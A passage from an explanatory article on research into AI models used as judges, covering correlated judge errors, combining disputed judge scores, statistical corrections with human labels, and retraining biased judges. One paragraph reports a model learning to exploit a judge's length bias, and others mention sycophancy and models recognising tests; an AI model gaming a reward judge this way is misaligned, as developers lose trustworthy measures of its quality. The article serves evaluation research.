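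Since models from two companies gave nearly identical results, Lai and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining, perhaps because the text contains too few African perspectives. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after the training that follows pretraining. Their method also reduces each model to three numbers, which could make different models look alike. And the pattern was less consistent when they built the models' and annotators' profiles from the same dataset, with young men from sub-Saharan Africa the least similar group for only two of the four models.

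If pretraining causes the bias, hiring more varied annotators won't fix a judge that isn't trained on their ratings. Young men from sub-Saharan Africa were already the largest of the ten groups in the study.

### Do people and AI judges struggle with the same cases?

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small AI judges on 1,600 summaries of news articles. The two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality had a correlation of 0.37.

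The researchers then looked for cases that were hard to judge. For each summary and criterion, they estimated the score each rater should give, based on the summary's quality and the rater's severity. They counted a case as hard if the actual scores were far from these estimates. The correlation between how hard cases were for people and for AI judges was only 0.15.

Some of that mismatch is probably noise, since a few human scores give only a rough idea of how hard a case is. But the two groups also had difficulty with different criteria. Consistency was hard for the AI judges in 75% of cases, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. So a developer who asks people to check only the replies on which AI judges waver will miss many cases that people find difficult.

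### Why ten judges aren't ten opinions

Asking one model the same question ten times mostly repeats its errors. Using different models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

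*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. It also tested two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the earlier formula for correlated raters, the pair is worth about one and a half independent judges.

Human raters, like AI judges, can share errors, but a developer can look for annotators with different backgrounds. It is harder to find AI judges that differ from one another, because there are few strong models and they are trained on much of the same text.

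### What to do when judges disagree

Liu and colleagues trained the same small model with each of five judges, all using the same rubrics. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, while the untrained model scored 0.257. The gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about half the gain from training with the best judge.

Training a model on the average of two judges' scores didn't beat training it on the better judge alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 as judges, the model trained on the average scored 0.307, while the models trained on each judge separately scored 0.296 and 0.338. Leaving out the roughly 5% of replies on which the two judges disagreed most raised the 0.307 to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from a different pair of judges, with the most disputed replies left out and more weight given to whichever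 judge was more confident.

These gains may be partly luck. The researchers chose the cutoff for "disputed" using 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and small changes to the cutoff had large effects on the score for those prompts. Dropping 5% of replies gave a score of 0.330, but dropping 2% gave 0.273, worse than dropping none. On science questions, the improvement over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant.

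Dropping disputed replies also can't remove a bias that both judges share. Liu and colleagues add that the method could discard a reply in which one judge spotted a danger the other missed.

Their experiments also show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a judge's biases. After training with one judge, 97% of the model's replies reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before. With a different judge, adding a penalty for length cut the share from 43% to 0.2% without lowering the test score.

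### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer can measure an AI judge's average error by having people judge some of the same cases. A method called prediction-powered inference then subtracts that error:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on the large set} - (\text{judge's rate} - \text{human rate on the small set})$$

Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of toasts and picks standard English over Scots 62% of the time. On another 400 pairs, the judge picks standard English 63% of the time and people pick it 55%. The judge's error is 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

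If the judge and the people disagree on 80 of those 400 pairs, the estimate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 from the 400 human labels alone. Even a million more AI judgements would only reduce the margin to 4.3, because the small human sample limits the precision.

The corrected figure estimates what those people prefer. If they mark Scots down unfairly, the correction restores their prejudice, even if the AI judge was fairer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested such corrections using the choices of Chatbot Arena users as the trusted labels. In the research on agreement described earlier, those users had the strongest preference for replies that endorsed mistaken moral and personal claims. Correcting a judge towards their choices could therefore make it more sycophantic.

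The corrections worked statistically. In three of six tests, the uncorrected judge's margin of error never included the users' true preference. The better corrections produced ranges that included it about 90% of the time, as intended, but these ranges were nearly 30 percentage points wide with only 40 to 50 human labels.

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to training. They calculate how much the training loss changes when AI labels replace human ones on the same pairs, then subtract that change from the loss on the AI-labelled data. For tasks including summaries and short dialogues, they report results close to those of training entirely on human labels.

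With few human labels, removing all of the judge's bias can make training very noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore keep some of the bias on purpose. With plenty of AI labels, the share that minimises the total error is

$$\text{share of bias kept} = \frac{\text{noise}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}}$$

where the noise is the variance that comes from having few human labels. If the noise equals the squared bias, half the bias stays. With four times as many human labels, only a fifth does.

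This makes sense for overall accuracy, but it could be unfair to a small group. If only 2% of pairs differ in dialect, 400 random human labels include about eight such pairs, far too few to measure the judge's preference between dialects. A developer who cares about dialect should collect extra labels on such pairs.

Human labels may also become outdated as the model being trained changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a judge's errors on one AI model's answers to biology questions, then used them to correct the judge's scores for both that model and another. The judge marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and the corrected scores ranked the better model as worse with high confidence. Labels collected on early replies could similarly mislead a developer after months of RLHF.

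### AI judges are easier to test and change

A big practical advantage of AI judges is that anyone with access can test them cheaply. Sunkavalli's audit took 110,571 requests and cost about $460. At that rate, the 80,000 ratings needed for the full test of rating scales proposed earlier would cost about $330. Paying human annotators a dollar per rating would cost $80,000.

Matched texts also work better with AI judges than with human raters, because a developer can send each version in a separate request and the judge will have no memory of the other. The model may still recognise an obvious test, so the texts should look like ordinary replies.

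If the test reveals a bias, the developer can retrain the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes adding a misleading cue to pairs of replies, checking that the better reply is still better, and rewarding the judge for picking it. To correct a bias against dialect, a developer could have a Scots speaker translate the better of two toasts into Scots and reward the judge for still choosing it. The correction would then affect every later judgement, but so would any error from a clumsy translation or any new bias from the retraining.
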